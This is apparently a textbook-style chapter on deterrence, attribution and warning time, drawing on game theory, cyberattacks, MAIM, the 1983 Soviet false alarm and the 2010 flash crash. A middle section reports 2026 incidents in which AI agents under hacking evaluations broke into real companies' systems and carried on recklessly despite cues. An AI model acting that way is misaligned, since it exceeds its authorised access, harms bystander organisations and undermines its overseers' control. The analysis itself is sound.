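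This is 4.8 when σ is 5 and 3.5 when σ is 10. When σ is 10, the error matters so much that extra effort does little to improve a worker's chances. Workers therefore make less effort, and the share of wrong hiring decisions rises from 16 to 31 percent.

More readings help only if their errors are independent. If a faulty meter always reads 10 percent too low, watching it for longer doesn't correct the error, so shortening the window does no harm. A sender can also choose a signal that needs little measuring, such as a deposit that a third party confirms exactly.

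If the cost of a signal depends on how long it lasts, the sender can send a stronger signal for a shorter time at the same cost. Setting aside four units of capacity for 15 minutes costs the same as setting aside one unit for an hour. The signal is four times as strong but the error only doubles, so the receiver can read it more easily. An agent that has to prove its good faith quickly should therefore make a large, brief sacrifice, up to the limit of its capacity.

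### Retaliation programmed in advance

The idea that states can make a commitment more credible by tying their own hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. An automated agent seems to offer an extreme version, because its owner can program it to retaliate after every alarm and can remove any means of stopping it.

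The threat deters only if the other side believes that the program works this way. In the earlier deterrence example, an attacker gained 2 points and lost 5 if the target retaliated. Suppose the program detects 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of rounds without one. If the attacker thinks there is a probability v that the program is real, and expects no retaliation otherwise, the threat deters when

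5 × v × (0.9 − 0.1) > 2,

so v must exceed 50 percent. An owner would like to announce such a program and secretly keep an off-switch, which would deter attacks without the risk of unwanted retaliation. A rival that understands this has good reason to doubt the announcement. Publishing the code isn't enough to remove the doubt. The rival must also be able to check that the agent is running this code and that the owner can't replace it.

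Checking the commitment is harder if the agent is a language model, because a rival can't just read its code to learn how it will behave. The rival could test it, but tests are noisy signals too. An agent that retaliates only nine times in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of retaliating in all of 20 independent tests. Testing also takes time, so the owner has to establish the commitment before a crisis begins.

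A verified program retaliates after a false alarm just as it would after a real violation. If false alarms occur in 10 percent of rounds, it is more likely than not to have retaliated against an innocent partner within seven rounds. If the partner runs a similar program, the two then keep retaliating against each other, and neither owner can stop them. Burning money as a signal carries no such risk, because a wasted expense harms only the sender.

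An owner could publish a program milder than permanent retaliation, such as one that forgives a third of apparent defections or limits each retaliation to a single round, and a rival could verify it just as easily. A deposit leaves even more room for judgement. An agent that would lose 4 points by not retaliating will carry out most threats, but it can give up the 4 points if it discovers that the rival didn't actually defect and that retaliating would destroy a relationship worth 20 points.

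## Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

The deterrence examples so far had only one possible attacker. An agent with several rivals may detect an attack and still not know whom to punish, because the evidence fits more than one rival. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with cyberattacks between states in mind. The same reasoning applies to the operator of a shared server who has to work out which of several agents overloaded it.

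The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as which systems failed, where the traffic came from and how the attacker wrote its code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual happened. The defender chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone, and the game ends.

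An attacker gains x points from an attack, and only it knows x. It loses 1 point if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K points when someone attacks it and gets back y points by retaliating against the guilty attacker. Because y is less than K, the defender would always rather have prevented the attack. If it retaliates against an innocent party, it gets y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. The defender therefore wants to punish the guilty, and its only difficulty is identifying them, whereas the agent in the previous section needed a deposit to make it carry out its threat.

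As in the earlier deterrence example, only the added risk of retaliation counts, so an attacker attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises that risk. The defender retaliates against a suspect if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. To calculate that probability for attacker i, let a be the chance that an attacker attacks in a given period, π the probability that its attack produces the observed signal, and π₀ the probability of the same signal when nobody attacks. Then

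suspicion of i = aᵢπᵢ / ( sum of aπ over all attackers + (1 − sum of a) × π₀ ).

Suspicion therefore depends on the technical evidence, through π, and also on how often the defender expects each rival to attack.

### Three ways to get it wrong

In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that hackers, apparently Russian, were trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

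In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm.

Misidentification occurs when the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered intrusions from Abu Dhabi into military networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

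### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

Suppose agents A and B use the same server and have the same number of opportunities to overload it. Every overload leaves the same evidence, which fits both agents equally well, and there are no false alarms. Each agent attacks at 20 percent of its opportunities, so after an overload each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. The operator's y is 0.55, which means it suspends any agent that is more than 45 percent likely to be guilty, so it suspends both after every overload.

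Now A's rate doubles to 40 percent. Suspicion of B falls to 0.2/(0.4 + 0.2), or one third, and the operator suspends only A. B has done nothing different, but it can now attack without being punished.

B will use this freedom to attack more, but only up to a point, because attacking more raises suspicion of B again. Suppose B's gain from an attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.25 points. When B faced certain suspension, a loss of 1 point, it attacked only when the gain was above 1, or 20 percent of the time. In the new equilibrium it attacks 33 percent of the time. At that rate, suspicion of B is exactly 45 percent, so the operator is indifferent about suspending B and does so after 84 percent of overloads. Although only A's motives changed, B makes about two fifths of the additional attacks.

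Baliga and colleagues prove in general that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. A defender makes a mistake if it concentrates on its worst enemy and ignores a minor one, because the minor one could then attack freely and let the worst enemy take the blame.

The effect is limited because, apart from false alarms, only relative rates matter. If A and B both double their rates, suspicion stays at 50:50 and both still face suspension. The model therefore has a single equilibrium. In models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, which makes crime safer for everyone, so the same town can settle at either a high or a low crime rate.

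An attacker can also plant evidence against someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that the best rival to imitate is aggressive, easy to imitate and, less obviously, one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence pointing to such a rival is usually right, so the defender trusts it. An automated agent with a distinctive, well-documented style may therefore be attractive to impersonate.

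### When better attribution helps

In the model, whether better attribution strengthens deterrence depends on which errors it removes and whether attackers know about the improvement. Governments often assume that any improvement strengthens deterrence.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects attacks it used to miss, and can tell who made them | Stronger |
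| It detects more attacks, and identifies attackers as well as before | Stronger |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| It stops noticing attacks by a suspect it could not blame with enough confidence to punish | Stronger |
| It detects more attacks, but cannot tell who made the new ones | Can be weaker |
| It gets conclusive proof of some attacks it already punished | Can be weaker |

Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence because the defender has more confidence in each alarm and so retaliates more readily. A party that doesn't attack is also less likely to suffer retaliation, so it has more to lose by attacking.

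The fourth row is less intuitive. An attack that the defender detects but cannot attribute still goes unpunished, and it makes the defender less sure who is behind other attacks that look similar. If the United States had been unable to detect teenage hackers, an intrusion that looked Iraqi would more likely have been Iraqi.

For the fifth row, Baliga and colleagues use an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Detected Israeli attacks always look Israeli, while half of detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent, and Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to.

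Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is no longer convincing, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks appear to come from Israel, so evidence against Israel becomes unconvincing too. As a result, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

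The last row can apply even with a single suspect. In another example, the United States sees traffic from North Korean servers after 75 percent of North Korean attacks, and 25 percent of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea takes 25 percent of its opportunities to attack. The United States then discovers code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks it detects. When it sees the traffic without the code, it has more reason to suspect a false alarm, and it retaliates half as often as before. North Korea's attack rate rises to 33 percent.

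For the operator of a shared server, this means tamper-proof labels on some agents' traffic could weaken the evidence against unlabelled traffic. The labels could still be worth having because they would also prevent unjust suspensions. But the operator should decide in advance how to respond to unlabelled traffic, since its doubts will otherwise make it more lenient than it intended.

### Committing in advance

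A threat made before an attack can affect whether the attack happens, whereas a defender deciding after an attack weighs only whether it would punish the right party. A defender that can commit itself in advance should therefore retaliate more often than it would later want to, though the increase should not apply to every signal. Baliga and colleagues show that this commitment leads every attacker to attack less, or at least no more.

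In their example, one attacker has an opportunity to attack in half of all periods. A strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while an ambiguous signal is equally likely either way. The table compares the two equilibria.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with an attack | 50% | 25% |
| Retaliation after a strong signal | 50% | 75% |
| Retaliation after an ambiguous signal | 50% | 0% |
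| Chance that an ambiguous signal follows an attack | 50% | 25% |

Retaliating after the ambiguous signal never deterred anyone. The defender without commitment retaliated only because attacks were so common that the accused was guilty half the time. Once a firmer response to strong signals has deterred half of the attacks, most ambiguous signals are false alarms, and the best policy is never to retaliate after one. In general, commitment favours retaliation after the more informative signals.

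Uncertainty about who attacked also changes which attackers a defender should focus on. Threats are most useful against an attacker whose attacks are easy to attribute, or one so close to indifferent about attacking that a little more risk would deter it. The most hostile attacker may not fit either description. Baliga and colleagues criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because location alone is weak evidence. Baliga gives similar advice in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018): "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off".

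An automated agent could commit to such a policy through a program that rivals can verify, provided that the program sets a threshold for evidence as well as a punishment. In the model, adding a milder punishment for doubtful cases, such as slowing a suspect's connection, can increase attacks. The defender sometimes uses it where it would previously have used the harsher one, so attackers have less to fear. Adding a more destructive punishment always reduces attacks in this model.

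That last result needs some caution because the game ends after the retaliation, so a player punished by mistake cannot strike back and start a feud. Baliga and colleagues suggest an extension in which everyone can both attack and defend. A wrongly accused player might then retaliate and spread the conflict. Or it might do nothing because it did not know who had struck it, in which case poor attribution would limit the damage.

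### Real intrusions that no owner ordered

In the model, every attack is intentional. In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Investigators could trace the intrusions, but knowing where they came from gave little indication of whether anyone had intended harm.

In the best-documented case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that its staff had logged more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and used AI to reconstruct them in hours instead of days. They still did not know which model the agent used or who was running it, and they had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

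On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, after an internal alert and an exchange of findings with Hugging Face. It announced this the next day. In OpenAI (2026), its first public account, the company explained that it had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

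For five days, then, the victim had excellent evidence of what had happened but almost none of who had done it or why. The evidence fitted an attack by a criminal group or a hostile state at least as well as it fitted a test. The AI company Anthropic had announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further malicious operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026. A program that retaliated automatically might also have hit a bystander, because OpenAI found that its models had routed some of their activity through someone else's account.

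Other cases soon followed. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Detection failed on both sides, because Anthropic had not noticed its own models' intrusions either.

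Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered a similar admission by Meta, and Willison (2026) noted that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. If those actions had affected a company in a hostile country, correct attribution would have led its investigators to the British state.

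In this situation, the defender can detect the attack, identify its source correctly and still be wrong to treat it as aggression. None of the model's three errors describes this. In the terms used earlier, it resembles an execution error by the owner, because the agents' decision rules selected the intrusions but their owners did not.

### Judging intention from the evidence

Even an owner with complete records can find intention hard to judge. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' motives, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, though they had not pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. It also regretted relying so heavily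 on the models' statements about their beliefs. A victim or a foreign government would have had much less evidence.

There was some evidence of intention. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agent had only simulated destructive commands to the cloud systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a careful spy would also avoid causing damage, so the agent's restraint is better evidence against sabotage than against espionage.

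The owners' behaviour was more informative. A deliberate attacker would gladly claim "Our model escaped during a test", because saying so risks nothing. But it would gain nothing by telling victims about an intrusion they had not noticed, and it would lose its access and invite punishment. Anthropic's notifications were therefore a credible signal that the intrusions were not deliberate. OpenAI's admission came after the victim had gone to the police, so it carries less weight on its own, but OpenAI also arranged for two outside organisations to assess how its models had behaved.

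Accidents also weaken deterrence of deliberate attacks, for the same reason that A's aggression protected B. Suppose a victim retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure that an AI-run intrusion was deliberate. If there is one accident for every nine deliberate intrusions, it is 90 percent sure and retaliates. If there is one for every two, it is only 67 percent sure and does nothing, so deliberate attackers escape retaliation. A laboratory that contains its test agents properly causes fewer accidents, which improves deterrence for all potential victims.

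The threat of retaliation can do little to prevent the accidents themselves, because an owner cannot decide against an intrusion it doesn't know about, although the prospect of liability might persuade it to spend more on containment. Clear information may influence the agents more directly. When Anthropic reran one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 gave up only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Accidents of this kind are therefore likely to remain a possible explanation for an intrusion.

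### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that depends on a still harder judgement, about what a rival is building. They consider states racing to develop superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles, because a state that developed superintelligence alone might be able to dominate all the others. If each state knows this, none should dare to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

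The main objection is that a state cannot respond to a project it cannot see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) distinguishes two dangers. A state might see a rival buy chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a breakthrough in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. The commentary adds that progress may come in sudden jumps, that the work takes place at many sites, and that the spying needed to track this work could provoke a conflict or help the spying state catch up.

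The earlier deterrence condition shows how much depends on observation. Let d be the probability that a rival sabotages a forbidden project and f the probability that it sabotages a permitted one by mistake. If sabotage costs a state L points and the forbidden project would gain it G, the threat deters when

(d − f) × L ≥ G.

With L = 5 and G = 2, the threat works if d is 70 percent and f is 20 percent. If the state hides its project well enough to reduce d to 50 percent, the threat fails. The rival could respond by striking on weaker evidence, but if this raises d to 90 percent and f to 60 percent, the threat still fails, because permitted projects are no longer much safer from attack than forbidden ones.

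*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues in reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to reduce the danger through inspections of data centres, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and graduated sabotage that starts with mild measures. They say states should respond if a large number of AI systems begin designing their successors without human involvement. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also consider some ambiguity about the limits useful, pointing out that no state has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

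The first part of this reply is persuasive. A state that fears domination will consider sabotage even if nobody has named the strategy, and rivals that have discussed their limits are less likely to attack by mistake. But the reply leaves the problem of observation mostly unsolved. Inspections would raise d and lower f, but they need the cooperation that the threat is supposed to bring about, and until states cooperate they have to rely on espionage. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also argues that the proposed limits are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could reliably stop progress.

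Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also object that the punishment is too small. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it risks little more by trying. Suppose sabotage stops nine attempts in ten and, when it does, the state loses only what it has invested. Trying is then unprofitable only if the investment is at least a ninth of the gain, and a state that hopes to dominate the world would value the gain very highly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against such a state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose slower and less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

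They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim could tell who was responsible. That is true of the victim's losses, but the victim must also recognise that sabotage took place and connect it with its own actions. Stuxnet damaged a strategic project for more than a year while the project's owners blamed bad parts. Sabotage that goes unrecognised can delay a project, but it cannot warn anyone to stop, so it cannot serve as the first step in a graduated series of warnings.

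Anonymity would also make sabotage safer for the saboteur. Several states might want to damage a leading AI project, some just to catch up, and each could expect the victim to blame the most obvious rival. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, open threats from one state would encourage covert attacks by the others. A project that stayed within the agreed limits might suffer almost as much sabotage as one that broke them, which would raise f and weaken the threat.

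The accidents of 2026 add another source of false alarms. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a rival country's AI company would look much like the start of a sabotage campaign. Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare their findings and settle the question within days. Two governments that had each threatened to disable the other's projects would have less reason to believe an explanation and perhaps less time to wait for one.

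## Short warning times and the incentive to strike first

A government whose sensors report incoming missiles has only minutes to check whether they are real. If those missiles could destroy its weapons on the ground, it may lose the ability to retaliate while it waits for better evidence. The short warning time therefore limits how sure the government can be when it decides whether to retaliate.

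Suppose the odds that an attack is under way are 1 to 10,000 before any warning. A sensor takes one independent reading a second. Each reading is alarming with probability 2/3 during an attack and 1/3 otherwise, so by Bayes' rule each alarming reading doubles the odds of attack and each reassuring one halves them. After n alarming readings in a row, the odds are 2ⁿ to 10,000.

| Alarming readings in a row | Probability of attack |
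|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 17 | 93% |

Reaching 90 percent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, takes 17 alarming readings. If the government has only ten seconds, it gets ten readings from this sensor, which can raise the probability of an attack to about 9 percent at most. Even that is unlikely, because all ten readings would be alarming in fewer than 2 percent of real attacks. A faster computer doesn't help unless it also brings in more evidence per second.

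In a crisis, a government starts from higher odds of an attack. If those odds are 1 to 100, ten alarming readings raise the probability to 91 percent. That confidence is justified if the crisis has made an attack 100 times as likely, but a government that overestimates its rival's hostility will be just as confident after the same ten seconds of evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent. Suppose that on one occasion in 1,000 a fault makes every reading alarming, whether or not there is an attack. Then an alarm, however long it lasts, is at most 1,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, so the probability of attack can't exceed about 9 percent. To be more certain, the government needs a second kind of sensor that doesn't share the fault.

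### The trade-off between speed and error

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general way to trade speed against error while developing methods for testing military supplies during the Second World War. In his sequential test, published in 1945, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the readings so far and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit, so the number of readings isn't fixed in advance. To get a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, the limits should be roughly (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

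With the sensor described above, the observer only has to track the difference between the number of alarming and reassuring readings, and stop when it is large enough in either direction.

| Lead needed to stop | Error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 second |
| 3 | 11% | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 3% | 14 seconds |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30 seconds |

A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 30 to reach an error rate of 3 percent, twice as many as the sequential test. After the first few seconds, every three extra seconds halve the error rate. An observer that has to cut its average time from 30 seconds to 7 makes over 100 times as many mistakes.

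Even a small error rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If the observer stops at a lead of 5 and the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, there are about 310 false alarms for every real one. How many false alarms a government should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do to it.

### When striking first pays

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because the other seems about to shoot, or because the other may expect him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate.

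Suppose peace costs each side nothing. A side loses H if its rival strikes first, F if it strikes a rival that was holding back, and B if both strike at once. Let p be the probability that the rival is attacking. Holding back loses pH on average, and striking loses (1 − p)F + pB, so striking first pays when

p > F/(F + H − B).

F is the loss from the retaliation that a first strike fails to prevent. In the next table, H is 100 and B is halfway between F and H.

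| A first strike destroys | F | B | Striking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the rival's weapons | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| About half | 50 | 75 | 67% |
| Few | 90 | 95 | 95% |

In peacetime, ten alarming readings imply a 9 percent probability of attack, which does not justify a strike in any of these cases. In a crisis where the odds of attack start at 1 to 100, the same readings raise the probability to 91 percent, which is enough to justify a strike in the first two cases but not in the third. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore reduce the risk of striking on a false alarm, even if the sensors are no more accurate.

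Each side's fear can also increase the other's. In Schelling's analysis, this requires something that each side can adjust by degrees, such as how readily its warning system sets off a strike. Suppose A used to strike only when alarming readings led by 17, but becomes nervous and now strikes at a lead of 10. If there is no attack, the chance that the lead ever reaches 17 is 1 in 131,072, and the chance that it reaches 10 is 1 in 1,024, so A is now 128 times as likely to strike by mistake. If B feared only a mistaken strike by A, B should now start from odds of about 1 to 78 instead of 1 to 10,000. B then becomes 93 percent sure of an attack at a lead of 10, so it lowers its own threshold to match. This makes B 128 times as likely to strike by mistake too, which gives A a reason to be nervous that it didn't have at first.

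### Small private doubts

If each side knows exactly how the other sees the situation, peace is an equilibrium in all three rows of the table, because each expects the other to hold back. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel show in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010) that this peace is fragile. They assume that each side makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the conditions that make attacking attractive, and that in some rare conditions a side would attack regardless of what it expected the other to do.

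Suppose two rival governments switch from peace to attack at the same point, and one government's estimate falls exactly there. Its rival's estimate is about equally likely to lie on either side, so the government must put the chance of an attack at about a half, however small the errors in the two estimates. It can hold back only if its threshold for striking is above 50 percent. With a threshold of 18 percent it would strike, so it has to switch to attack under somewhat safer conditions. The same reasoning applies at the new switching point, and so on until no peaceful conditions are left. Peace survives private doubts in the second and third rows but not in the first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a repeated version, in which an attacker would also lose the value of future peace.

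They also find that weapons always help deter attacks when there are no private doubts, but can help or harm when there are. More weapons make an attack on a peaceful rival more costly, but they can also make it worse to be the side that waited. Suppose an arms build-up raises F from 10 to 20 and the extra loss from waiting, H − B, from 8 to 45. The threshold for striking first then falls from 56 percent to 31 percent, so peace no longer holds when there are private doubts. Unequal strength can help keep the peace in their model.

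### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds onto the satellite's sensors caused the false alarm.

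Petrov later told journalists that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. These reasons for his judgement fit the calculation at the start of this section. All five alarms came from one system looking at the same sunlit clouds, so the last four added little evidence. If the alarms had been independent and each had doubled the odds of attack, together they would have multiplied the odds by 32. The small number of missiles was evidence against an attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, while most faults would show only a few, seeing so few divides the odds by nearly 100. The radar was a second kind of sensor that clouds in the satellite's view could not affect.

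It is less clear how close the incident came to war. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. The Russian mission to the United Nations disagreed in a 2006 press release, saying that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, without confirmation from radars, satellites and intelligence reports. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but Petrov did lack the authority to launch anything. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had to decide what to do, with less time than he had.

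Petrov's account also has limits because it comes mostly from interviews he gave many years later. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been certain and put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. If his superiors had shared that estimate, Schelling's calculation would have favored striking if a first strike could have destroyed nearly all American weapons, and waiting if half would have survived. American missile submarines at sea made it implausible that a first strike could destroy nearly all of them.

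*Introduction*, which opens the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable containing Horowitz's article, describes another false alarm, taken from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

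### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading systems misread each other's activity too quickly for people to step in, whereas in the 1983 case people had to interpret a machine's warning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

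At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contract's price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

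The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. That works when the volume comes from many investors who want to buy for their own reasons, but not when programs are passing the same few contracts back and forth. Volume then reflects the programs' reactions rather than demand, so watching it for longer would not have corrected the mistake.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one episode isn't enough to establish that it caused the recovery. The pause also didn't protect individual shares, which the Chicago exchange didn't control. Some kept falling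 after the pause, and a few traded for a single cent.

The official report is also incomplete in one respect. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large sell orders that day without intending to carry them out. He pleaded guilty the following year. Regulators said his orders contributed to the imbalance in the market, so at least some of the misleading signals were deliberate.

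The crash shows how fast programs can amplify each other's errors, but the comparison with war has serious limits. The five-second pause worked, but it relied on an exchange that could stop every participant at once, and no authority can do that to two armies. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices after the crash, whereas nobody can cancel a missile strike. Most importantly, a trader who was unsure what was happening could stop trading and be safe. Many did, which protected them but left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. A state whose weapons are vulnerable may fear being destroyed during a pause, and so may think that waiting is its most dangerous choice.

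### Does AI leave more or less time?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders will not let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the most important decision they could ever face. It therefore rejects the most dramatic version of what many researchers expect, which is that AI will make wars escalate too fast for people to intervene. It also rejects such conclusions when others draw them from AI models' choices in simulated crises. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions.

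According to the commentary, weapons that leave leaders less time to respond are a danger. Traditional warning systems gave leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. Defenders detect them later than ordinary intercontinental missiles, though they are not much faster. Leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas anyone proposes. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and leaders had time to reject them.

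The loss of warning time may be smaller than this suggests, because a rocket lifts these weapons into the air and satellites can still detect its flame. Confirmation from ground radar arrives later, however, so a government might have nearly as many minutes of warning as before but spend most of them with only satellite evidence. This is a serious loss, since the absence of radar confirmation was one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the satellites.

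Horowitz argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state gains little by automating its response and has good reason to avoid an unreliable algorithm. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept more risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States. The table of strike thresholds supports this reasoning. A state in the first row may have to act at a probability of 18 percent, so it values speed, while one in the third row can wait for near certainty.

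AI could also affect that confidence. Drones and sensors linked by AI might track missile submarines or mobile launchers that used to be hard to find, and the *Introduction* treats this as a reason to expect more pressure to strike first. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. An attacker would have to locate every launcher at the same time, send the locations to its own forces and strike before the launchers moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily. But a state that merely suspects a rival has solved these problems may act as though its forces were vulnerable.

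Fast conventional wars could create similar pressure. According to Horowitz, a state that expects to lose within hours might adopt a policy of launching on warning, before any missile lands, or let commanders in the field use nuclear weapons without further orders. He finds good arguments on both sides of whether AI will raise the risk of nuclear war, and hardly any evidence yet to decide between them.

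However, Horowitz observes that if algorithms recognise a launch sooner, they can "buy back time" for leaders. Suppose a missile arrives 20 minutes after launch, and detecting and analysing it takes six minutes, which leaves leaders 14 minutes to decide. If AI reduces both steps to one minute in total, they have 19. With a weapon that gives only eight minutes' warning, the same improvement gives them seven minutes instead of two. Faster analysis therefore helps most when the warning is shortest. The *Introduction* adds that AI could help leaders to pick out signals from noise, although its overall view of the short to medium term is pessimistic.

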